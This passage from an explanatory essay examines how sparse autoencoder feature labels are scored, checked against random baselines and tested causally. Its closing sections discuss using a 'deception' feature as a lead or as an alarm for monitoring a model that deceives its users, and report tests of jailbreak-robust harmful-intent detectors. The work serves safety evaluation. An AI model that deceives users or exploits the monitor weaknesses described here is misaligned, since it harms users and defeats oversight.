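Real networks also have non-linear steps, so the argument is exact only for a single linear layer. In simulations with small random networks, Heap and colleagues found signs that these networks preserve this structure and may even make their inputs sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in language models. Added sparsity can't explain the high scores by itself, because any structure a network adds to pure noise has no connection to the text, and the noise control did score near chance.

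The published examples include features of random networks that were active on a single word or token. One feature of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on the word "papers", and its label correctly named that word. Another was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, training equipment or Asics shoes. In a model with random weights but trained embeddings, a feature was active on the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. A label such as "the token 'lat'" would be accurate and could score very well, although it would not describe any computation that the network learned.

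It is therefore fair to defend the score by saying that it measures whether a label predicts activity, which these labels do. Heap and colleagues themselves say that an SAE may faithfully describe the simple computation a random network performs, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. They object to inferring learned computation from a high average score.

Subtracting the random model's average from the trained model's doesn't isolate the learned part either. If 80% of features score well in a trained model and 75% in a random one, the share of the trained model's features that reflect learning could be much larger than 5%, because training may have replaced most of the simple token features with more complex ones that are about as easy to explain.

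The baseline may also be weaker outside language. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure considerably better from trained models than from random ones. In text, a rare word often corresponds to a specific concept, so a feature that only tracks the word looks meaningful. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, doesn't necessarily appear as a rare, separate part of the input.

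### Counting the tokens behind a feature

To show the difference that the scores missed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. They took the texts that activate a feature most strongly and added up its activation on each token. If pₜ is the share of the total that falls on token t, the token entropy of the feature is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

With logarithms to base 2, a feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0. A feature whose activation falls equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. If 90% of the activation falls on one token and 10% on another, the entropy is about 0.5.

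In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. But high entropy alone is no sign of learning, because the noise control had the highest entropy of all. Only entropy and the fuzzing score together separate the three cases:

| SAE trained on | Token entropy | Fuzzing score |
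|---|---|---|
| Noise control | High throughout | Near chance |
| Randomised models | Mostly low | High for single-token features, lower for features with more varied triggers |
| Trained model | Rises in later layers | High for some features with varied triggers too |

The features that distinguish the trained model from a random network are active on many different tokens and still have an explanation that works. In a random network, when a feature is active on many different tokens, those tokens usually share no theme that an explainer could name.

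Token entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, and the paper presents it as preliminary. A feature that is active on "bank" only in texts about money would have an entropy of 0, although the network must use the context to tell a financial bank from a river bank. A feature that responds to "small", "Small" and "SMALL" would have a higher entropy but require much less understanding. For a claim about a particular feature, checking whether the label adds anything to a list of tokens would be more informative.

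### Feature dictionaries with frozen parts

A language model can have learned a great deal while the SAE that reads it has learned very little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by leaving the language model intact and restricting the SAE. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder baseline, every feature keeps a random decoder direction throughout training, but the encoder learns freely.
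- In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen encoder baseline, the encoder directions stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

To measure interpretability, they sampled 200 features from each SAE and had GPT-4o mini label them. A second copy of the model then used each label to try to separate 50 activating texts from 50 random inactive ones, a form of detection scoring. The paper's summary gives average scores of 0.90 for fully trained SAEs and 0.87 for the baselines. (The main text gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen version of the same SAE type.) High-scoring features in the restricted dictionaries had labels such as "words expressing kindness" and "names of sports teams".

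These labels are much more abstract than "the token 'lat'" because the language model here, Gemma 2 2B, was trained. Its activity already distinguishes kind words from others, so even a poor dictionary can pick up the distinction. High scores in this experiment therefore cast doubt on how much the SAE's training contributed, but not on whether the language model has learned the concepts.

The paper also reports that the baselines match trained SAEs in other respects. These are its results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

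| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explained variance is the share of variation in the model's activity that the SAE reproduces. Probing measures how accurately a single feature identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Causal editing measures whether swapping features can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

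The summary compares baselines with trained SAEs, reporting 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The probing baseline is the frozen decoder and the causal editing baseline is the soft-frozen decoder, so no single baseline matches the trained SAE on both. Choosing the best of three baselines for each measure makes the baselines look stronger, just as choosing the best of many labels inflates a label's score. Across two language models and several layers, with three seeds each, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. These results fit the paper's more cautious statement, that the gains from learning are modest, better than the claim that the baselines match.

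### What a frozen decoder leaves free

An agreement score compares a label with a feature's activations, which the encoder alone computes. The decoder influences what the encoder learns, but an encoder trained with a frozen, random decoder can still learn when to activate each feature. So a frozen decoder is a good null model for claims about a feature's direction, but a poor one for claims about when the feature is active.

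Chanin took a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B, shuffled the decoder directions among its features, and ran the automated interpretability test again. The average score was 0.790 both before and after. When he gave the SAE random weights and adjusted its threshold so that about as many features were active at once as before, the score fell to 0.694, with a standard deviation between runs of only about 0.01. How much of that 0.694 comes from guessing depends on the proportion of test texts that activate the feature.

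The frozen encoder baseline supports the same conclusion. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, whereas fully trained SAEs averaged 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues stress that this is still a modest fraction of highly interpretable features for random directions. Some random directions probably score well because a high threshold selects the inputs whose activations lie furthest along the direction, and those inputs will sometimes share a word or topic. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, this will happen often.

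So the score does fall when the part of the SAE that determines activity has learned nothing. This agrees with an early comparison from summer 2023, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, in which learned dictionaries scored higher than various baselines on OpenAI's simulation pipeline.

The soft-frozen decoder, which supplied the score closest to that of a trained SAE, also has more freedom than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. The activity at this layer has 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. A direction that must stay at 0.8 with its starting point can still reach

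√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

with any target at a right angle to that starting point, almost thirty times the typical value.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 random directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out close alignment, but partial alignment is still possible and may be enough to be useful. They also tightened the limit to 0.95, which lowers the reachable similarity to 0.31. Probing scores then fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68, so good scores on those two measures don't require much freedom to adjust the directions. The published comparison omits interpretability scores at the tighter limits.

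The frozen decoder results still matter because researchers often use a feature's decoder direction to change a model's behaviour, assuming that the feature's label describes what the direction represents. Since shuffling the directions leaves the score unchanged, a high score can't support that assumption.

### Dictionaries with known features

A more direct test is to build artificial activity from known features and see whether an SAE finds them. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated each data point as a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They matched the SAEs' settings to the data, with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at once. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity to some SAE feature was above 0.8.

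In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered about 43%. In a simpler version with equally common features, two of the types explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. An SAE can therefore reproduce activity fairly well with a dictionary that contains few of the features that produced it.

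It is less clear what this implies for real models, because the case where features are equally common is very hard even for an SAE that starts with the right directions. When the SAE measures how strongly one feature is present, the other active features interfere. If an active feature typically has a strength of 1, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.48. A threshold of 1 would then detect about 10 of the 20 active features and wrongly flag nearly 60 of the 3,180 inactive ones.

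The same calculation for the size of the Gemma SAEs, with 160 of 73,728 features active in 2,304 dimensions, gives about 80 correct detections and only 13 false ones. It assumes that real features resemble random directions, which they may not. Still, the 7% to 9% figures are better treated as evidence that explained variance can mislead than as an estimate of how many features real SAEs miss. TopK's advantage is another reason for caution about the simulation, because on Gemma, frozen versions of TopK did about as well relative to the trained version as the baselines for the other types did.

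Chanin used a more elaborate artificial model to test the benchmarks themselves. It has 16,384 known features, some arranged in hierarchies, so he could construct a perfect dictionary for the 4,096 most common ones and compare it with 35 trained SAEs. One benchmark, Spurious Correlation Removal, starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading association, for example because all the doctors in its training data are men. The benchmark removes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. At the standard setting, which removes ten features, the perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the trained SAEs. With 500 features removed, SAEs that matched the true features more closely tended to score lower.

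Probing did better. In most of the tests on features the SAEs should have learned, its scores rose clearly with the SAE's true quality. But when the probe could use 16 SAE features to detect a single true feature, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

This check could not include automated explanation scores. The closest substitute is Oikarinen and colleagues' study of final-layer neurons with known functions. It tests whether a score identifies the right label, but not whether an SAE has found the right features.

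### Reporting a score with its baseline

Heap and colleagues recommend routinely including randomised baselines in such evaluations. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that anyone who proposes a new type of SAE should train the three frozen baselines on the same data, use several seeds where possible, and compare the new SAE with the baselines separately on each measure. Each SAE in their study took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so one set of baselines would take only about a day and a half.

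The right baseline depends on the claim. Researchers who claim that an SAE has revealed what a language model learned need to compare that model with a randomised one. If they claim that a new training method finds better features, they should compare against an SAE with a random encoder, because a random decoder would barely change the agreement score.

A null model can also be part of the scoring rule. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights, the connection strengths inside a network, in models where training sets most weights to zero. It scores each explanation on ten held-out portions of data. A weight counts as interpretable only if its average score is at least 0.75 and reliably above what a weight without an interpretation would get. By this rule, about 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights were interpretable in two sparse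 models, compared with about 1% in a similar dense model and almost none in a dense control model. To learn how much of the 15% comes from training and how much from sparsity alone, a researcher would have to apply the same rule to a sparse network with random weights.

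## Does a high score show that the model uses the concept?

Comparisons with randomised models can show that a feature's activity reflects something the language model learned, but a model can carry information that it never uses. An agreement score measures only the information a unit carries, because it compares the unit's activity with the inputs, not with what the model does afterwards.

### A unit that nothing reads

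Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give an example that is small enough to check by hand. In a network with three units, the output is the sum of units 2 and 3. Suppose the units respond to two kinds of text as follows:

| Text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a year | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions no year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

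The label "mentions a year" fits units 1 and 3 perfectly, with an IoU and a correlation of 1 for both. But the output doesn't depend on unit 1, so setting unit 1 to zero doesn't change it. Setting unit 3 to zero changes the output for the first text from 1 to 0. Both units carry the information, but the network uses only unit 3. Unit 2 would also change the output if it became active, but it is never active on ordinary text.

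Real networks also seem to work without many of their labelled units. Freiesleben cites a follow-up to Network Dissection in which removing units lowered performance on a class of images by around 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 units matched to "airplane" in one network would probably do little harm to its recognition of airplanes. That doesn't follow, because the 37 units may be copies of one another, in which case the network could still recognize airplanes after losing any one of them but fail after losing all 37.

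### Swapping one value between two prompts

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change it inside the model and look at the output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* did this with interchange interventions, which give a neuron the value it has on a different prompt. To test a neuron labelled "years", the procedure is:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation at the year.
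2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", which it would normally complete with 2024.
3. During this second run, replace the neuron's activation at the year with the recorded value. Leave the rest of the input and the other neurons in that layer alone, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Read the next token. If the model takes the year from this neuron, it should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, or gives some other answer, the test has failed.

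Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the swap produces the expected answer. The explanation predicts a specific new answer for each swap, whereas it predicts only some kind of damage from deleting a neuron. The inserted value is also one that the model produces on a real prompt.

However, to pass the test, a neuron has to carry information about which year is present, and the label "years" doesn't imply that it does. A neuron that was equally active on every year would deserve the label, and the model might use it to recognise that a year is present. But the neuron would have the same value on 2000 and 2023, so swapping the values would change nothing.

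### Explanation scores did about as well as chance

The experiment used GPT-4's 2023 explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The team chose six concepts that together covered about 80,000 explanations, or 27% of the total, and wrote two tasks for each:

| Concept | Share of explanations | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert miles to kilometres |
| Verbs | 9% | Put a verb in the past tense |
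| Locations | 4% | Name the capital of a country |
| Names of people | 1% | Choose the right pronoun for a name |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Name the day after a given day |
| Plural inflection | 0.1% | Choose "was" or "were" |

For each task, the team collected at least 30 words or phrases on which GPT-2 XL answered correctly, and paired the resulting prompts at random to make 256 tests. It then swapped groups of neurons, ranging from 1% of a layer to the whole layer. It chose the neurons by explanation score, at random, or by activation correlation, which ranks neurons higher if they are active on the concept's tokens and inactive on the other tokens in the test prompts.

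Neurons chosen by explanation score had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Numbers were the only exception. Activation correlation was by far the best guide throughout, even for numbers. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the layer's effect.

The design may be partly responsible for the explanation scores' failure. If only 0.3% of a layer's neurons have explanations about time, a group containing 6% of the layer must consist mostly of neurons with other explanations, and could hardly do much better than a random group. Numbers had the most explanations, which may be why they were the exception. But a lack of relevant explanations can't be the whole reason, because 9% of explanations were about verbs and the scores still did no better than chance for verbs.

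The experiment is good evidence against using those explanation scores to decide which neurons to edit. But it does little to show that agreement in general is uninformative about causes, because activation correlation is also an agreement measure and it predicted causal effects well.

The two rankings differed in ways that favoured correlation. Each explanation score was computed on other texts and for a different explanation, so a neuron that responded strongly to the years in the task could rank low because GPT-4 had labelled it badly. The correlation ranking compared all neurons on one concept, using the test prompts themselves. It also favoured neurons that were active where the swap happened. Swapping a neuron's value there has no effect if the value is zero for every year.

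Even correlation didn't identify individual neurons that mattered. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 such neurons, so 20% is still about 1,280. The team found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. In the middle and later layers, the behaviour changed only when the team swapped several consecutive layers.

### What ordinary text leaves open

Correlation beat random choice, which is a low standard. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compare scores based on activations with a direct calculation of a feature's effect in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* They prove that observing activations and outputs is not enough, in general, to determine what an intervention will do.

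The three-unit network shows why. Suppose a second network has the same units, but its output is unit 3 alone. The two networks always agree on ordinary text, because unit 2 is always zero there. If somebody raises unit 2 to 1, the first network's output rises and the second's stays the same. Nobody could have predicted this difference by testing the networks on ordinary text, however much they used.

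Researchers who have the model's weights can do better by calculating the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when each part of the activity changes slightly. For a small edit, the expected effect is

effect ≈ average over prompts of (edit · gradient)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In the first network, the gradient is (0, 1, 1), so it correctly shows that unit 1 has no effect and that unit 2 could have one.

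Guo and colleagues removed single SAE features and checked whether the answer became more or less likely. Gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe, which here measures how the output varies with a feature's activity, predicted it in 17% to 35%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably partly because the probe uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens.

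In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An activation-based method had ranked 39 features for this task. Removing the top feature barely changed the probability. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although this altered the model's activity only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, but they also found that features chosen by gradient generally had larger effects on new prompts than features chosen by correlation.

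Work on steering, in which researchers amplify a feature to change what a model writes, is consistent with this. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best choice across several tasks and steering methods. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found a Kendall correlation of only about −0.07 between an SAE's interpretability score and how much its steering improved when researchers selected good features. Because this study compared whole SAEs, it leaves open whether well-explained features within one SAE steer better.

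### Grading a description by a feature's effects

A description can also say what a feature does to the model's output, and it then needs a different kind of score. The faithfulness measure in FADE is one. Paulo and colleagues proposed another, called intervention scoring. It measures whether a description becomes easier to guess for a reader who sees text that the model wrote with the feature amplified:

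S = average of [log p(description | text with the intervention) − log p(description | text without it)]

The probabilities come from a language model. Suppose it gives the description "reputation" a probability of 0.001 after reading the normal text and 0.004 after reading the altered text. The score for that pair is log(0.004/0.001), or about 1.39.

The strength of the intervention has to be the same for all features. If a researcher amplifies a feature enough, the model may repeat a single word whatever the prompt, and the effect becomes trivial to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted each intervention until it changed the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed average amount, measured by KL divergence. They used 30 prompts per feature for scoring. Each prompt stopped at the first token on which the feature was active, and the model then wrote up to eight more tokens.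 A language model wrote the descriptions after seeing which tokens the intervention made more likely on ten other prompts.

These scores were clearly higher for a trained SAE than for a random SAE or for shuffled descriptions. They also had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. For example, amplifying one feature of Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, but the inputs that activate the feature have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6.

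The negative correlation means that features with easily described triggers tend to have effects that are slightly harder to describe. It doesn't mean that accurate labels predict effects badly, because the fuzzing scores were for descriptions of what activates a feature and the intervention scores were for separate descriptions of its effects. A feature with a low agreement score may still have a clear role if the description covers its triggers instead of its effects.

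*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports a feature that is strongly active on words such as "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it makes the model repeat "school", as if it were completing "primary school". The paper finds that features seldom have both a high input score and a high output score, and that the two kinds of feature tend to appear in different layers.

### How often triggers and effects differ

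*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual feature descriptions, based on activating texts, with two kinds based on the feature's effects. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activity into scores for the next token, and gives the explainer the tokens with the highest and lowest results. TokenChange, the only one of the three methods that intervenes in the model, amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

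They then tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, a judge saw three sets of texts, one written with the feature amplified and two with other features amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

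For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the usual descriptions, which are based on what activates a feature, passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange, which are based on the feature's effects. So the usual descriptions give some information about a feature's effects, but less than the effect-based ones. The usual descriptions did better on the input test, and combining the methods improved results on both tests.

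Choosing explanations by their agreement score didn't close the gap. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the team also tested published explanations that had been chosen by simulation score. These passed the input test 90% of the time, compared with 86% for ordinary ones, but still did worse on the output test than descriptions based on effects.

The team also compared the usual description with the VocabProj description by hand for 100 features:

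| Relation between the two descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different, but together they give a fuller account | 23% |
| The effect is a more general version of the trigger | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

One feature was active mainly on sentences about business and finance, and amplifying it made the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which a reader would not have inferred from either one alone.

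All 100 features had descriptions that passed both tests, so the share with no clear relation could be higher among features in general. The output test is also noisy and used only three prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering effects vary with the prompt and sometimes go against the intended direction. Descriptions of a feature's effect therefore need testing on new prompts, as descriptions of its triggers do on new texts.

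### Reaching the right answer by the wrong route

Even an intervention that works as predicted can mislead. In the three-unit network, suppose a researcher swaps a direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally, instead of a single unit. The difference between the two texts is (2, 0, 1), and the swap copies only the part that lies along this direction, which is (1, 1, 0). Adding that to the text without a year gives (1, 1, 0) and an output of 1, the same as if the text had mentioned a year.

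The experiment appears to succeed completely even though the network never computes its answer this way. The swap reads the information from unit 1, which does not affect the output, and writes it into unit 2, which is normally inactive. It does not involve unit 3. Removing the direction from the text with a year also seems to confirm the mistaken conclusion, because it leaves (1, −1, 1) and the output falls from 1 to 0. An SAE feature with this direction could have a perfect agreement score and pass both tests.

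*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) described this illusion and proposed checks for it. A researcher can drop the part of the direction that has no influence on the output and repeat the swap. In the example, this leaves only unit 2, which is zero on both texts, so the effect disappears, which reveals the illusion. A researcher can also check whether the influential part varies on ordinary inputs. Unit 2 doesn't, which is a warning sign.

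The problem gets worse when researchers train a direction to have a large effect. With a direction that mixes all three units equally, the swap copies (1, 1, 1) and the output is 2, although copying the entire state gives only 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that copying part of the state can have a larger effect than copying all of it only if the rest has the opposite effect. Here the rest is (1, −1, 0), which lowers the output by 1.

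Such excesses are common. On the benchmark CausalGym, distributed alignment search, a popular method that learns which direction to swap, scores a median of two to three times as high as copying the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the effect of the whole input instead of rewarding larger effects, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect is therefore not stronger evidence by itself, and researchers should report the effect of copying the whole state next to it.

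An intervention that has no effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the concept. If two units hold the same information and the next layer needs only one of them, removing just one has no effect, even though the model uses both.

### Assumptions behind a causal claim

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make causal claims should state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the evidence to support one causal explanation over its rivals. A swap, for example, identifies the route a model uses only if it doesn't open a normally dormant route. Claims about SAE features also assume that the dictionary contains the model's own features rather than just one of many possible sets. Successful steering can't test this assumption, which is a concern because dictionaries with mostly random directions came close to trained ones at causal editing.

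Lin and Liu write, "Validation is not identification." They report that none of 30 interpretability papers had a section on identification assumptions, but this is weak evidence because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, where no such section would appear. A smaller check of the main text of ten papers also found none, but one person did the coding and the sample was not random.

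One of the ten was the GPT-2 XL study, which Lin and Liu fault for assuming that single neurons are the right causal units. This seems a little unfair, because the team also swapped groups of neurons and entire layers, and concluded that individual neurons are probably not the best unit of analysis.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims by three kinds of question, using a framework from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For a model that refuses harmful requests, the questions are:

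- Does some internal activity go together with refusal? Observation can answer this.
- Does changing that activity change how often the model refuses? This requires an intervention.
- Would a particular change have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it actually answered? This also requires assumptions about everything that stays fixed.

An agreement score measures only how well a description predicts when a feature is active, so it is observational evidence. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. The count depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so it reflects ambiguous wording at least as much as wrong conclusions.

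### Interpretability as engineering

Some researchers think these demands focus on the wrong thing. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Nanda and others to judge interpretability by its results on practical tasks, chosen so that success would bring researchers closer to their real goal. On this view, an engineer who wants a model to write in French needs a direction that reliably produces French, whether or not the model normally uses that direction.

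Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that a feature can be useful for control even if the explanation of how it works is wrong. But usefulness is also a demanding standard, because simpler tools may work better. They cite a benchmark for controlling a model's output language in which a method based on SAE features scored 42.3, while one that just took the difference between average activities scored 84.5. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

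Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practical task is informative only if it carries over to other situations, and that whether it does depends on why the method worked. They cite classifiers built on SAE features that failed when the data changed.

In the three-unit network, removing the mixed direction of units 1 and 2 brings the output to zero on every text with a year, which would satisfy an engineer. But if an unusual text activates unit 3 and not unit 1, giving (0, 0, 1), the activity has no part along the mixed direction. The intervention then removes nothing, and the output stays at 1. Setting unit 3 to zero would still bring the output to zero.

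## What does a high score license in a safety claim?

An engineer might rely on a feature's label when editing a model's activity, and an investigator might use it to choose which conversations to read. A monitoring team might raise an alarm whenever the feature is active, and a company might treat the feature's inactivity as a sign that its model is safe. All of them could cite the same agreement score, but each would need different additional evidence.

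### Validity belongs to a use

Educational psychologists face this problem whenever somebody uses an old test for a new purpose. Messick (1989) argues in *Validity* that evidence must support the actions people base on a score as well as their conclusions, so a new use may need fresh evidence. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) sets out an argument-based approach. People who want to use a score first write out each step from the score to the decision and what it assumes. They then look for evidence on those assumptions, especially the doubtful ones.

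Suppose a university gives new students 30 algebra questions and sends those with low marks to a remedial course before they take calculus. This use assumes that:

- the markers graded the answers correctly
- students would get similar marks on 30 other algebra questions
- students who are weak in algebra tend to struggle in calculus
- the remedial course helps them

A reliability study supports only the assumption about other questions. If the remedial course is useless, the university has no good reason to use the test this way, even if the test measures algebra perfectly. (Under the causal definition of Borsboom and colleagues, this would not be a problem of validity, but the university needs the same evidence whatever it calls it.)

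Suppose researchers find an SAE feature in a chat model, and a language model labels it "deception". In a detection test with 100 activating texts and 100 random inactive ones, the grader sorts 190 correctly, for a score of 0.95. With 200 texts, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way, so the label would probably do about as well on other texts chosen the same way. Lamsiyah and colleagues' proposed rubric for claims about SAE features would count this as moderate evidence for the label. For stronger evidence, they want tests with hard negatives and a check that the label doesn't fit similar features equally well.

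A high score for the label "deception" also may not show whether the feature tracks the model deceiving its user, which is what people who worry about safety want to know. The activating texts might be novels with a lying character, news stories about fraud and essays on propaganda. The label fits all of these, even if the feature responds only to deception as a topic. The detection test can't distinguish a feature for the topic from a feature for the act unless its texts include cases where only one is present, such as a model writing honestly about a con artist or deceiving someone in a conversation about spreadsheets.

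### A lead for an investigator

The least demanding claim is that the feature gives good leads to an investigator who wants to find out whether the model deceives people. The investigator reads each conversation before drawing a conclusion, so a wrong lead only wastes time. Suppose one in 10,000 of all conversations is deceptive, but one in 20 of the conversations that activate the feature is. Among 200 conversations that activate the feature, about ten would be deceptive, while 200 random ones would probably include none. The feature can therefore save the investigator a great deal of work even though 95% of its leads are wrong.

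This claim lacks evidence that following the feature finds more problems than spending the same hours another way. A trial could test this by giving some investigators the feature labels and others a simpler tool, then counting the confirmed problems each group finds.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a case where such a lead was useful. They had used SAE features to inspect a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, and one of the features that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks. When the team looked at the prompts, it found that only the harmless ones included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. A classifier could have learned to recognise questions instead of harm, so the team removed such formatting differences. The feature's label didn't have to be exactly right, because the team could check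 the prompts directly.

The team isn't sure it would have noticed the problem using only ordinary classifiers. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports similar results from simple methods without SAEs. According to Smith and colleagues' description of that work, one could find such flaws by looking at the texts that an ordinary classifier responds to most strongly. So SAE labels can produce good leads, but it is unclear whether they produce better ones than simpler methods do.

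An SAE's average score can also be a poor guide to how useful its labels will be. Averages usually give every feature equal weight, but an investigator who looks at the features active in a conversation sees the common ones far more often. Suppose 9,900 features are each active on one token in 10,000 and score 0.95, while 100 features are each active on one token in five and score 0.55. The plain average is 0.95, but the average weighted by how often each feature is active is only 0.57, because about 20 of the 21 features active on a typical token come from the low-scoring group. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages.

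### An alarm

A monitoring team needs to know how often the model is deceiving someone when the feature is active. A balanced detection score doesn't measure this rate, because it doesn't reflect how rare deception is among the monitored conversations. The team could estimate the rate by having people read a random sample of the conversations the feature flags. If half of 200 flagged conversations turn out to involve deception, the true share is probably between 43% and 57%. The sample is fairly easy to collect, because the feature picks out the conversations to read. Judging them is harder, because a false statement is deceptive only if the model had information showing it was false.

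The estimate applies to the conversations people have now, and users may later try things that the sample didn't include. The DeepMind team prepared for this when it tested whether features of Gemma 2 9B could identify prompts with harmful intent. It put some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It also made harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The team kept back two jailbreaks and two harmless transformations for the final test. These two transformations asked the model to repeat the text in capitals or find synonyms for its key words. A detector that had only learned to recognise violent vocabulary would do badly on the final test.

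The team compared SAE features with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the model's activations at one layer. After training on about 4,000 labelled prompts, the probe had an AUC of more than 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. Single SAE features did much worse and could not separate even the training prompts well. After the team trained the SAE further on chat data, the best single feature came close to the probe in some cases. Combinations of about 20 features did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the new ones. The further training closed only about half of the gap.

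The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to clean the linear probe's training data. It also covered only one concept, "harmful intent", which may be a mixture of many things that the model represents separately. According to Smith and colleagues, Apollo Research found that linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour, while a study of biological misuse found a slight advantage for SAE features. A classifier trained for the job may work better than a well-labelled feature, so a monitoring team needs to compare the two.

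Even the linear probe's high AUC would not justify treating every alarm as real. At an AUC of 0.999, a harmful prompt still ranks below an average of one in 1,000 harmless prompts, and harmless prompts may outnumber harmful ones by far more than 1,000 to one. Ordinary prompts are probably easier to classify than the test's deliberate near misses, so the error rate in practice could be much lower, but someone would have to measure it.

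### A label that changes with the dataset

The feature that responded to question marks would have looked like a good detector of harmless prompts until somebody tested it on a dataset in which harmful prompts were questions too. This problem is older than SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the language model BERT by collecting the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron or a direction in its activity. Within one dataset, these sentences often shared an obvious pattern. When the team searched another dataset, the same neuron or direction often seemed to stand for something else.

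The team called this an interpretability illusion. A neuron can seem to represent one simple concept when it actually responds to something far more complex. This happens partly because each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences, and partly because sentences that lie close together in BERT's activation space tend to have similar meanings. The sentences at the far end of almost any direction will therefore have something in common, but what they share depends on which sentences the dataset contains.

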